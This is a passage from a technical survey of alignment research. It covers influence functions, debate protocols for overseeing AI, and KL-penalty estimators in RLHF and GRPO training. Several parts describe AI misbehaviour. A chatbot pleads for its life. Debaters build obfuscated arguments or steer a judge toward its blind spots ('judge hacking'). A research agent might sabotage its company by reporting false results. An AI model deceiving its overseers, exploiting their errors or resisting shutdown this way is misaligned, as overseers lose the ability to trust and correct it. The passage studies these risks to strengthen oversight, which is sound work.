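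Grosse and colleagues checked EK-FAC against the proximal Bregman response but left open how well that response reflects what happens in training. They expected it to miss large reorganisations inside a network, such as the formation of complex circuits. That weakens the case that the model imitates rather than plans, because a document that helped build an ability early in training might score low on a measure based on small changes to the finished model.

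### Groups of examples

Developers often want to know the influence of a whole group of documents, such as everything from one website. The linearised formula adds up the members' separate influences. If someone removes both 1 and 10 from the four observations, the gradients are 3 and −6, and the formula predicts 4 − 3/4 = 3.25, but the true answer is 2.5. In this model, removing half the data always makes the predicted move half the true one, however many observations there are, so a large dataset no longer helps. Bae and colleagues likewise found that the linearisation error rose sharply as they removed more of the data.

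Adding up the influences of individual documents also does not account for redundancy. If two documents state the same fact and either is enough to teach it, removing one changes almost nothing, but removing both may leave the model without the fact.

*Groups Don't Move as One* (Choi, Heo and colleagues, 2026) points out that a group's summed influence can be near zero because its examples have little effect or because their large effects cancel. Its method sorts the group into clusters of examples with similar predicted effects, then adjusts each cluster's weight using the curvature of the removed examples' losses. On logistic regression and two small image networks, this predicted changes in test loss better than adding up the individual influences did. The experiments measured accuracy against the proximal Bregman response, so they don't show whether the estimates also came closer to the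 results of retraining.

### Influence on a distribution of models

Retraining on the same data gives a different model each time because the starting parameters and the order of the examples are random. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines an example's influence as the change its removal makes to the distribution of models that training could produce. The change can be in the average of some measurement, its variance, or the shape of the distribution. In a small regression task, removing one point barely moved the average prediction but greatly increased the spread between runs.

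They also think that tests against retraining have been too harsh. Suppose removing an example changes the average test loss by 0.001, while the loss varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05. Getting the standard error down to half the effect would take 20,000 runs with the example and 20,000 without, so a poor match with a few retrained models may be mostly noise. Fixing the random choices doesn't remove the difficulty, though, because Schioppa and colleagues found that predictions lost accuracy even in deterministic training.

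Their main theorem starts from unrolled differentiation, which tracks an example's effect through every training step. Let r be the sensitivity of the parameters to the removed share ε. For ordinary gradient descent with learning rate η,

$$r_{t+1} = (I - \eta H_t)\,r_t + \eta\,\nabla L(z,\theta_t)$$

The first term carries forward the effect of earlier steps and the second adds the effect of the current one. With the four observations, a starting estimate of 0 and a learning rate of 0.5, the predicted effect of removing the 10 is −1.25 after one step and −1.69 after three. With more steps it settles at −1.5, the value the influence function gives.

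Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove a similar result without assuming convexity or a unique minimum. If the learning rate shrinks suitably and training settles at a local minimum, the sensitivity converges to the influence function, plus a possible component in directions where the loss is flat. The proof also requires that training approach the minimum fast enough, and that the example's own loss have no slope in the flat directions. They expect the sensitivity to grow without limit at a saddle point, where the loss still falls in some direction. On a concrete-strength dataset, the two methods' predictions reached a correlation of about 90% late in training, and the flat directions hardly mattered.

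A second theorem treats trained parameters as random draws, with lower-loss parameters more likely to be drawn. As the randomness shrinks to zero, shifting each draw by the influence function is the best small correction for removing a training example, as measured by KL divergence.

The convergence theorem doesn't require a unique minimum, but it still requires training to converge, and non-convergence was the largest part of the gap for Bae and colleagues' transformer. The theorem also applies only to the undamped formula with the full Hessian, so it doesn't cover EK-FAC calculations on a language model whose training stopped early. MAGIC, the method used in *MathaMAGICal* (2026), avoids the approximation by computing the exact derivative through a single training run.

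### Whether a later justification counts

A proof that comes after the method is as strong as one that comes before it. The original guarantee still holds for the models it covered. The later results prove different claims, so their value depends on whether anyone needs those claims.

The straight-line approximation to the proximal Bregman response is, by construction, the damped Gauss–Newton formula. A high correlation between the response and the formula therefore shows that the approximation is accurate, but not that the response is worth knowing. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily such a match can arise. It takes a plain similarity score between two examples, which involves no training, and constructs a one-step update whose effect the score gives exactly, up to a constant factor. The paper also uses logistic regression on clothing images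 to compare definitions of influence without approximation error. The inverse-Hessian response and a single gradient step ranked the training examples in nearly unrelated orders.

The substitute is good enough for some purposes. Bae and colleagues argue that finding mislabelled examples doesn't require an exact prediction of retraining. Schioppa and colleagues corrected models' mistakes with a few further training steps on influential examples, a small change of the kind the formula describes. But to know whether a chatbot would still plead for its life if developers had filtered out stories like Hal's, we would need to predict the result of retraining.

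Mlodozeniec and colleagues' result is closer to the original aim, because unrolled differentiation defines an example's effect on training without reference to the formula. Where its conditions hold, the result would suit a developer deciding what to leave out of the next training run. It would be less suited to an investigator who wants to know why one released model misbehaved, because that model is a single draw from the distribution, and an example that matters little on average may have mattered a great deal in that run.

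## What theorems say about debate with a limited judge

Like influence functions, debate replaces a procedure that would take too long. Ideally, a careful person would check every step behind an AI system's answer before training rewarded it, but nobody has time to do this for a long contract or a large program. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018) that two AI systems argue about the answer in front of the person instead.

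Both debaters see the question, state an answer and take turns making short statements. The judge then picks the debater who gave the most true and useful information. One side's win is the other's loss, so developers can train both by having a model play against itself, as they do for Go. If the question is where to go on holiday, one AI system, Alice, might propose Alaska and the other, Bob, might propose Bali, which is warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge has to settle only the point on which the debate ends, rather than compare all the merits of the two places. The proposal assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether this holds in a given setting.

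### The PSPACE theorem

Their theorem replaces the human judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, which means that its number of steps is at most some fixed power of the length of the question, such as n³. On its own, H can answer the problems in the class P. If one AI system can supply evidence x for H to check, H can also handle NP, the problems of the form "is there an x that H accepts?" A second system that attacks the evidence adds a "for every", and each further turn adds another layer:

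$$\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\,\exists x_2\,\forall x_3 \cdots\; H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, x_3, \ldots)$$

This means there is a first move such that, for every reply, there is a second move such that, for every reply, and so on, H accepts.

For example, suppose two players alternately remove one, two or three stones from a pile of ten, and whoever takes the last stone wins. To decide whether the first player can force a win, a judge working alone might trace all 274 ways the game can go. In a debate, Alice claims that the first player can force a win and plays first in a single game against Bob, so the judge only has to count stones. Alice takes two stones, then answers each of Bob's moves so that the two moves together remove four, and she takes the last stone whatever Bob does. With 12 stones, her claim would be false, and Bob could win by answering her moves in the same way.

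When the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. For each of these problems, there is a polynomial-time judge for whom optimal play gives the right answer.

PSPACE includes counting problems that are far too large to check directly. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes below 16, when there are six. Bob asks for the count in each half, and Alice says four below 8 and three from 8 to 15. Bob disputes the upper half. Alice says that one of the three is below 12 and two are from 12 to 15. Bob disputes those two, and after two more splits Alice is defending the claim that 15 is prime. The judge only has to check that the counts add up at each split and whether 15 is prime. For the primes below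 2^100, a range of about 10^30 numbers, the same debate takes only 100 splits.

The theorem has three main assumptions:

- The debaters have unlimited computation.
- Both debaters play optimally.
- The judge answers the last small question correctly.

Irving and colleagues call their complexity results analogies and don't expect machine learning to solve every problem in PSPACE. Most later work has tried to avoid assuming unlimited computation.

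### Obfuscated arguments

In 2020 Beth Barnes described a problem that arises when the debaters have limited computation. One debater can make an argument that both know contains a mistake, although neither can find it.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) give Barnes's example in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. Alice claims that x, the product of two very large primes, is prime. Both debaters know from a fast test that this is false. Alice divides the numbers between 1 and x into ten intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor of x. Bob has to pick an interval to dispute, Alice divides that one into ten, and so on. To choose correctly, Bob would have to know a factor, and no known algorithm can find one in polynomial time. If x had 617 digits and Bob chose at random, he would reach a factor about once in 10^616 debates.

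The judge cannot solve this by ruling against every argument that Bob doubts. If x were prime, Alice could make the same argument honestly, and a judge who saw only the debate could not tell the two cases apart. A Bob with unlimited computing power would factor x, so the PSPACE theorem still holds, but it does not apply to debaters that anyone can build. Barnes's experiments produced obfuscated arguments without anyone planning them, which suggests that training could too.

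### Doubly-efficient debate

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids the problem by making Alice write out the whole argument. Bob then points to one step, and the judge checks only that step. Suppose Alice drafts a contract and justifies every clause in enough detail for a patient lawyer to check. If the contract is sound, Bob has no bad step to find, even with unlimited computation. If it isn't, at least one step is wrong, and Bob can find it by checking the steps one at a time. For an argument of T steps, an honest debater needs time proportional to about T log T, and the number of human judgements doesn't depend on T.

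This version of the theorem assumes that people always give the same answer to the same question, while a second version lets their answers vary at random. In the second version, Alice states how likely people are to agree with each step. For example, she might say that three quarters of raters would find a flaw in a certain caffeine study. If Bob objects, the judge asks raters about that study. Small errors in these probabilities could add up over thousands of steps, so the proof requires the conclusion to be robust, meaning that changing each probability by at most ε changes the chance of reaching the conclusion by at most Kε. The number of human judgements is then proportional to K² and does not depend on the length of the argument.

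A constant number of judgements can still be large. With K = 1, the published protocol requires about 20 million human judgements of the disputed step. The theorem was also checked by computer, in a version with different constants.

The larger drawback of doubly-efficient debate is that it covers fewer problems. It works only if a person could in principle check a written argument of polynomial length from beginning to end. The original theorem also covered arguments of exponential length, which the debaters explored along a single path. The doubly-efficient theorem also assumes that the debaters can predict human judgement accurately at every step.

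### Prover-estimator debate

A later protocol by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, first posted in 2025, returns to short debates that explore one path. Alice again splits a claim into subclaims, but Bob now states how probable each subclaim is instead of looking for the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim, says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and earns a reward in proportion to the error. The debaters repeat this on the chosen subclaim until a person can judge what remains.

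Suppose Alice has hidden one false subclaim among ten and neither debater knows which it is. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1, and the error falls to about 0.01 if Alice hides a false claim among ten again in the next round. Alice therefore gains almost nothing from obfuscation, as long as Bob assigns the right probabilities.

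A dishonest Bob could exploit this. If a conclusion requires 100 subclaims, all of them true, Bob can claim that exactly one is false, with each equally likely to be the false one. He then gives every subclaim a probability of 99%, which is almost right, but gives the conclusion a probability of zero. The protocol can therefore vindicate an honest Alice only if her argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong when each subclaim's answer has at most an ε chance of being wrong. The argument with 100 essential subclaims has ρ = 100.

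The guarantee has two parts. If Alice is honest and has a stable argument whose subclaims Alice can answer, Alice's expected reward is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the depth of the debate. For any strategy Alice uses, Bob has a strategy that limits Alice's average reward to about 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions Alice answers correctly. Only the first part requires stability, so an unstable argument fails even when its conclusion is true. This errs on the side of safety, because the protocol cannot distinguish unstable arguments with true conclusions from those with false ones.

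The second part is weaker than it may seem:

- It is only an average-case guarantee, so Alice could still be wrong every time on a small share of questions.
- The bound on Bob's computation contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims. This is about a billion for ten subclaims and about 10^89 for 99.
- Bob's strategy depends on Alice's. The proof constructs it by correcting Bob's estimates against the true answers, which nobody has, so it shows that a good Bob exists but not that training will find one.

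The main theorem in an earlier preprint was wrong because it defined stability through conditional probabilities, which depend on the answers to other subclaims. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error and worked with the original authors on a July 2026 revision, which instead uses the probability of each subclaim separately.

### Debate with a limit on sensitivity

In October 2026 the same three researchers and Jonah Brown-Cohen published a simpler protocol for the same class of problems in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). Alice splits a claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob can object that the conclusion is too sensitive to mistakes in the subclaims. If he does, Alice loses at once. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random, with suitable probabilities, and the debate continues with that subclaim.

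Suppose a claim is true if most of the 99 papers on a subject support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so Alice must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Even if Bob doesn't know which papers those are, he can pick one of the 66 at random and have at least a 17 in 66 chance, slightly more than 1/4, of finding one that doesn't support the claim.

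If Alice defends each paper with another argument of the same kind, for five levels, Bob reaches a false claim at the bottom with a probability of at least (1/4)^5, or one in 1,024. The debaters therefore need about 1,024 runs to expose a false conclusion, and about 4,700 to expose it with 99% probability. The bottom level contains 99^5 claims, or about 9.5 billion.

If Alice had said that only 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, a single bad paper could overturn the conclusion. A random check would find that paper only once in 50 tries, and five levels of such checks would take about 312 million runs. Bob would object, and Alice would lose even if all 50 papers were sound.

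The general rule uses a quantity from complexity theory called fractional block sensitivity. Call a set B of subclaims critical if changing Alice's answers to exactly those subclaims would reverse the conclusion. Bob gives each subclaim i a weight tᵢ of zero or more, and makes the total as small as possible while every critical set still has a weight of at least 1:

$$\rho = \min \sum_i t_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i \in B} t_i \ge 1 \;\text{ for every critical set } B$$

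This minimum, ρ, is the sensitivity of Alice's argument. If it exceeds an agreed limit, Alice loses. Otherwise, Bob picks subclaim i with probability tᵢ/ρ. When Alice's conclusion is false, correcting all of Alice's wrong answers would reverse it, so the wrong answers form a critical set. Their total weight is at least 1, so Bob picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ. With 66 supporting papers, each gets a weight of 1/17, and ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. With 50, each paper is critical on its own and needs a weight of 1, so ρ is 50.

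This argument works for every individual question, so the guarantee holds even in the worst case. Honesty is also a dominant strategy, meaning that each debater does best by following the protocol honestly whatever the other does. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable than in prover-estimator debate, where Bob's best strategy changes with Alice's.

The protocol still excludes many true claims, because an honest Alice has to find an argument of low sensitivity and know the answers to its subclaims. A mathematical proof with 1,000 essential steps has a sensitivity of 1,000 if Alice presents the steps as a single list. The argument that x has no factor in any of ten intervals has a sensitivity of 10, so a limit of 4 would rule it out both in Barnes's example and for real primes. Li and colleagues consider the restriction natural where people's judgements are imprecise, because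 an argument that fails if any one judgement is wrong deserves suspicion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring computer-checked proofs for mathematics and reserving debate for claims that rest on many pieces of evidence.

### Why better protocols need more than a black box

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol of this general kind can do much better. They treat human judgement as a black box: a protocol can query it but cannot inspect how it reaches its answers. They then combine an honest Bob and the judge into a single checker that sees Alice's entire tree of subclaims and can interact with her without limit.

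If every step of the argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ and the tree has d levels, there is always some set of bottom-level answers that would reverse the conclusion and that the checker is unlikely to ask about. Unless it asks about one of them, it sees exactly the same thing whether the conclusion is true or false. With m questions, the checker's probability of accepting can therefore differ between the two cases by at most

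$$\frac{m}{\rho^{d}}$$

With ρ = 4 and five levels, 100 questions give a difference of less than 10 percentage points. A checker that is right at least 95% of the time in both cases needs at least 922 questions, close to the protocol's 1,024 runs. The bound assumes that the bottom-level questions are all different. It counts Bob's questions as well as the judge's, so it is consistent with doubly-efficient debate, where the judge checks a single step but Bob may have to examine every step.

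A better protocol would have to use some knowledge of how human answers relate to each other. Complexity theory shows how much this can help. In 1992 Adi Shamir proved that a polynomial-time verifier can check any PSPACE computation by questioning a single untrusted prover. But the proof uses the program that defines the computation, and Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras point out that the theorem is false for computations that consult a black box. Nobody has a program for human judgement, and Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could extract one. They hope a weaker assumption will be enough.

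*How to Avoid Debate* (2026), by Liyan Chen, Yael Tauman Kalai and Zoe Xi, removes the need for a second debater in two cases. In the first, the conclusion survives errors in a small fraction ε of the human answers. Its sensitivity is then at most 1/ε, so this case resembles the condition that Li and colleagues use. In the second, the answers follow a low-degree polynomial, so some answers determine others. The lower bound doesn't apply to this case because the human answers are no longer treated as a black box, but people's judgements would have to follow such a polynomial.

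### How much a judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits a judge must read, from the question and the debate together, to decide correctly. It proves that this number grows only logarithmically with the question's length for exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly, a version of PSPACE that allows some fixed extra information for each question length.

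The judge saves time by having the debaters work out the verdict and checking only one step. Any procedure for reaching a verdict can be written as a circuit of simple logic gates. After the debate, Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one he says is wrong. The judge checks that gate by reading its number, its claimed output and its two inputs. For a circuit of s gates, this takes about log₂ s + 3 bits, so 23 bits are enough for a million gates.

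If the answer depends on every bit of an n-bit question, the judge has to read at least log₂ n bits, and choosing at random what to read saves at most a few bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues put the number of bits read at around 20 for a million-bit question, which is close to this minimum. A judging circuit whose size is the square of the question's length would raise the upper bound to 43 bits, which is still tiny.

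These numbers assume debaters with unlimited computation, so obfuscated arguments are again possible. Each bit also matters more when the judge reads so few, because a judge who misreads the disputed gate may reach the wrong verdict. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the logarithmic scaling holds when the debaters have limited computation or the judge is an opaque language model, and whether debates between real models show similar scaling.

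### Judges with systematic errors

All of these protocols still assume that the judge's last answer is correct. The theorems define the correct answer to a bottom-level claim as whatever the judge says, or is likely to say if answers vary. When people are mistaken, the theorems guarantee only that debate finds the conclusion that follows from people's answers, including the mistaken ones.

Random mistakes do less harm than systematic ones because a protocol can ask several times and take the majority answer, but they can still make dishonesty hard to detect. In the example with five levels, a dishonest Alice may lose only one run in 1,024. A judge who wrongly rejects one true claim in 1,000 would make an honest Alice lose about as often. Irving's essay *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* treats a judge as a source of random answers and requires the whole procedure to be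 safe even when some of those answers are systematically wrong, since asking again does not fix systematic errors.

Konstantinos Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), argues in the talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* that debaters can steer an argument towards such blind spots. A judge may be right about 99.9% of claims, but a debater trained to win will look for the other 0.1%. Even when Bob chooses at random where the debate goes, Alice designs the subclaims and could build an argument from claims people tend to get wrong. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Voudouris, Witte and Akata call this judge hacking and consider it crucial for judges to be reliable in the worst case, over every claim the debaters could reach.

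Voudouris proposes a jury as a partial remedy. If seven jurors are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 97% of the time. But if a question invites a common misconception, so that each juror has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority is right 29% of the time, and a larger jury is right even less often. In experiments with panels of identical AI judges, the vote did not correct a false belief that most of the panel shared.

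### What the theorems leave to experiments

The PSPACE theorem and its successors are about the rules of a game, so a developer who wants to rely on debate also needs evidence about the systems that play it. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what a complete argument would require. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Theirs is about an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. It has four main claims:

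- Training has made the system good at debate.
- A system that is good at debate is mostly honest.
- The system will not become much less honest after release, because training continues.
- The setting in which the system works can tolerate some errors.

The theorems mainly support the second claim, and only if the judge is reliable enough and the problems have suitable arguments. To support the first claim, developers need evidence that training has explored enough strategies to come close to optimal play. Prover-estimator debate offers a partial test, because Alice's average reward falls below a known threshold if Alice is often wrong. However, the test assumes that Bob has learned to play well. The third claim depends on how the system behaves when its tasks change, and the fourth depends on how much damage a single wrong answer can do. An average-case guarantee might be enough for a system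 that runs thousands of small experiments, where a few false results would matter little, but not for one that could cause a disaster with a single action.

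## Experiments on the KL penalty

Theorems about the KL penalty assume that training subtracts β·KL(π‖π_ref) from the reward, but some widely used training programs apply a different penalty without their users noticing. Even when the penalty is applied correctly, the theorems guarantee little about the true reward, so researchers have tested whether the penalty limits over-optimisation, in which the proxy reward rises while the true reward stalls or falls.

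### Estimating the divergence

Training programs estimate the KL divergence from answers that the policy has just written. Two estimators are common. The simpler one, k1, is the log-ratio itself:

$$k_1(y) = \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

The other, k3, adds a correction that averages zero, because e^(−k1) is the ratio π_ref/π, whose average over the policy's outputs is 1:

$$k_3(y) = k_1(y) + e^{-k_1(y)} - 1$$

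Suppose a prompt has two possible outputs, A and B. The policy gives each a probability of 0.5, while the reference model gives A 0.999 and B 0.001. Then the k1 estimate is −0.69 for A and 6.21 for B, and the k3 estimate is 0.31 for A and 5.22 for B. Both average 2.76, which is the true KL divergence. Many developers prefer k3 because it is never negative and usually varies less from sample to sample.

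Programs also differ in where they put the estimate. Early RLHF systems subtracted it from the reward. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1, adds it to the loss instead. The loss is the quantity that training software differentiates and then reduces. The placement changes which penalty the policy is trained on.

### Why the placement matters

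The average penalty is the sum of π(y)k(y) over all outputs. When training changes the policy, both factors change:

$$\nabla \sum_y \pi(y)\,k(y) = \sum_y k(y)\,\nabla\pi(y) + \sum_y \pi(y)\,\nabla k(y)$$

The first sum on the right accounts for changes in how often the policy gives each output, and the second accounts for changes in each output's estimate. If the estimate is part of the reward, the reinforcement learning algorithm treats it as a fixed number, so the update includes only the first sum. If the estimate is part of the loss, the software differentiates it for outputs already drawn, so the update includes only the second.

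Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, analyzed the case where the estimate is in the loss. For k1, π∇k1 equals ∇π, so the second sum is the gradient of the total probability, which is zero because the total is always 1. In the loss, k1 therefore applies no penalty on average and only adds noise. In the reward, k1 gives the correct gradient because the second sum, which is missing there, is zero.

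For k3 in the loss, the second sum is

$$-\sum_y \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi(y)}\,\nabla\pi(y) = \nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$$

This is the gradient of the KL divergence with the two models swapped, rather than the gradient GRPO's penalty was intended to follow.

In the example, the slope of the intended penalty with respect to A's probability is log(0.5/0.999) − log(0.5/0.001), or −6.91. The negative sign means the penalty pushes A's probability up, towards the reference. GRPO's slope is −0.999/0.5 + 0.001/0.5, or −2.00. If B's reference probability were one in a billion, the intended slope would be −20.7, while GRPO's would still be −2.00. The magnitude of the intended slope grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, explain that the slopes differ because the intended gradient depends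 on the logarithm of π_ref/π, while GRPO's depends on the ratio itself, which can't fall below zero.

Putting k3 in the reward gives a slope of −4.91 here, which looks closer to the intended one. But if A's probability had already fallen to 0.1, the slope would be +0.88, and the penalty would push the policy further from the reference. This is because k3 is large for an output that the policy gives much less often than the reference does, and the reinforcement learning algorithm makes outputs with large penalties even rarer.

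### What the swapped penalty allows

With the swapped divergence, the best policy is no longer the reference probability times e^(r/β), divided by a total. Tang and Munos give the new optimum as

$$\pi(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\lambda - r(y)}$$

where λ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the earlier example with three outputs, the intended penalty raises the rarest output, which has a reward of 10, from 0.01% to 65%. The swapped penalty raises it to 90%. If the rarest output had a reference probability of only one in a billion, the intended penalty would hold it to about 0.002%, but the swapped penalty would still allow 90%.

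GRPO also rescales its rewards. It samples a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Vojnovic and Yun analyze the case where a question has two possible answers and one always gets the higher reward. With groups of two, GRPO converges to a policy that gives the higher-scoring answer a probability of at least 1 − β, whatever its nonzero reference probability. At β = 0.04, which they cite as the default in a popular training library, this minimum is 96%. With the intended penalty, an answer with a reference probability of one in a trillion would end up at about 7%.

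In practice, training can only reinforce answers that the policy produces, and a one-in-a-trillion answer will almost certainly never come up. The protection against such answers then comes from the limited number of samples, and the KL penalty adds little.

The bounds on rare events change as well. With a limit of 1 nat on the intended divergence, an event that is one-in-a-billion under the reference can rise to a probability of at most about 6%. The same limit on the swapped divergence allows 63%, however rare the event is under the reference. Other uses of the penalty also depend on its direction. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) suggests using reinforcement learning with a KL penalty to condition a predictive model on an observation, which relies on the optimum under the intended divergence being a Bayesian posterior.

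These calculations treat an answer as a single choice, but language models write one token at a time. Most implementations that put the penalty in the loss calculate it separately for each token and ignore how that token affects the divergence later in the answer. An opening phrase may add almost nothing to the penalty and still lead to text that the reference model would hardly ever write. Tang and Munos show that k3, used this way, doesn't follow the gradient of any standard divergence between whole answers.

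### Training runs with each setting

To see how much these errors matter, Tang and Munos first trained small policies that choose among 100 options, for which they could calculate the exact gradient. When the only goal was to reduce the divergence, the divergence grew with k1 in the loss, probably because the noise made the policy drift. With k3 in the loss, it fell, but more slowly than with the correct gradient. When they added a reward, drawing more samples per step brought the policy closer to the intended optimum with the correct gradient, but closer to the swapped optimum with k3 in the loss.

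The difference nearly disappeared when Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on maths problems. At β = 0.001, the correct gradient and k3 in the loss gave about the same reward at each level of divergence. They think this is because the policy stayed close to the reference, where the divergences in the two directions are almost equal. They then trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, so that the two started far apart. The correct gradient steadily reduced the intended divergence, while k3 in the loss made little progress. So the error is small when the policy is near the reference but large when it is far away, which is when the penalty is most needed.

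In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) compared all four combinations of estimator and placement. They began with a model that generates sequences of zeros and ones, where the chance of a one depends on how many ones came before. This model is simple enough that the divergence and its gradient have exact formulas. In 200 trials with 1,000 sequences each, only k1 in the reward gave a gradient with little bias, and k3 in the reward gave the most biased gradient.

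They then trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 maths problems, with β between 0.05 and 1:

| Setting | Slope in the two-output example | Divergence it follows on average | Result of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | −6.91 | Intended | Stable, highest scores |
| k3 in the loss | −2.00 | Swapped | Stable, lower scores |
| k1 in the loss | 0 | None | Often unstable |
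| k3 in the reward | −4.91 | Intended minus swapped | Partial or complete collapse |

With k1 in the loss, Llama was unstable at every β except 0.1. Qwen at β = 0.05 was stable and performed about as well as with no penalty, which is expected if the penalty averages zero. With k3 in the reward, both models collapsed at least partly at every β. Shah and colleagues suggest that this setting's high bias and variance caused the collapses. Its tendency to push a straying policy further from the reference policy could also have contributed.

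Of the two stable settings, k1 in the reward, which gives the correct gradient, did better than k3 in the loss. For Qwen at β = 0.05, the average relative gain was 6% on maths tests and 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology questions. For Llama, the gains were 16% in maths and 4% in the sciences. In another run, Shah and colleagues put k3 in both the reward and the loss, which supplies both sums and restores the correct gradient. This also beat k3 in the loss alone, so the advantage doesn't seem to come from k1 itself. They couldn't fully explain the advantage, even after measuring the policies' variety and their distance from the reference.

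A larger β lowered the scores in both stable settings, and the run without a penalty did best in a test on predicting the inputs and outputs of computer programs. The reward came from checking answers against known solutions, so there was no faulty reward model to guard against. The penalty helped when the policy learned from samples generated by older versions of itself, as it does in many large training systems. Training became unstable without a penalty, and either stable setting prevented this.

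### What stable training implies

GRPO's setting trains well even though its gradient is wrong, because the swapped divergence is also lowest when the policy equals the reference. A developer watching the scores and the measured divergence would see nothing unusual, since the k3 estimate is accurate and only its gradient differs from the intended one. Stable training is therefore poor evidence that a program applies its stated penalty. A better check is to compare the gradients on a model small enough to calculate them exactly, as both papers did.

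An estimator can also give the correct gradient when its estimate of the KL divergence is wrong on average. A third estimator, k2, is half the squared log-ratio. Its average is not the KL divergence, but Tang and Munos show that differentiating it in the loss gives the intended gradient for a single choice. In the two-output example, its average slope is −6.91.

In simple cases, GRPO is still guaranteed to move the policy towards a known optimum, but that optimum isn't the one DPO starts from or the one the bounds on rare events describe.

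### Why the correct setting can fail under GRPO

Shah and colleagues recommend putting k1 in the reward by default. Their main experiments used an algorithm that compares each answer's reward with the average of the others but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. GRPO does divide by it, and Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* that putting the KL penalty in GRPO's reward made training collapse for all three Qwen3 models they tried.

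They attribute the problem to GRPO's division of rewards by their standard deviation. If all four answers in a group are correct and earn a reward of 1, GRPO normally learns nothing from the group. Subtracting a penalty with β = 0.001 from answers whose total log-ratios are 2, 3, 4 and 5 changes the rewards to 0.998, 0.997, 0.996 and 0.995. Dividing by their tiny standard deviation then turns the differences from the average into 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. These are as large as the usual differences between right and wrong answers, so the penalty has its full effect on this group no matter how small β is.

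For rewards that are either 0 or 1, Yao and colleagues show that the rescaling makes GRPO maximise 2 arcsin √p, where p is the chance of a correct answer. The weight on the reward therefore varies between prompts: it is 2 when p is 0.5 and about 10 when p is 0.01. The rescaling also distorts a penalty that is included in the reward beforehand.

Their remedy is to rescale the original rewards first. The program then subtracts, for each token, β times the sum of the log-ratios from that token to the end of the answer, which also restores the effect on later tokens. On problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), the percentages solved in at least one of 16 attempts were:

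| Model | No penalty | Penalty in the loss | Penalty in the reward | Penalty after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 25.8 | 27.2 | Collapsed | 27.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 29.4 | 46.5 | Collapsed | 41.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 53.1 | 51.3 | Collapsed | 63.9 |

The corrected penalty did much better on the largest model, but the usual penalty in the loss did better on the mid-sized one. A more faithful gradient restores the connection to the theory, but these results don't show that it reliably produces a more capable model.

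### Clipping the log-ratio

Some programs also clip log-ratios, which can be extreme for rare answers, to between −τ and τ to keep training stable. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, analyse how far the objective a developer then measures can be from the one they want, which uses the true reward and the unclipped divergence.

Their bound has three parts. The first comes from testing a limited number of prompts and answers, and it shrinks as the developer tests more. The second comes from errors in the reward model, which a chi-squared divergence can magnify. The third is the clipping error, which doesn't shrink with more data but is at most β times the average amount that clipping removes.

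In the two-output example, B's log-ratio is 6.21. Clipping it at 5 lowers the measured divergence from 2.76 to 2.15, and drawing more samples does not correct the error. Clipping also removes the unlimited penalty that made the intended direction valuable. B's penalty would be 5 whether its reference probability was one in a thousand or one in a billion.

A lower threshold makes the measurement less noisy but less faithful. Tang and colleagues derive a rule for how many of the most extreme log-ratios to clip to balance the two. With four answers per prompt and 95% confidence, the rule clips about 4.4% of all log-ratios for 10,000 prompts and about 0.44% for a million. With ten prompts, the rule sets the threshold to zero, which removes the penalty altogether. The rule minimises an upper bound on the error rather than the error itself, so a looser or tighter bound could lead to a different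 threshold.

### Tests with a simulated true reward

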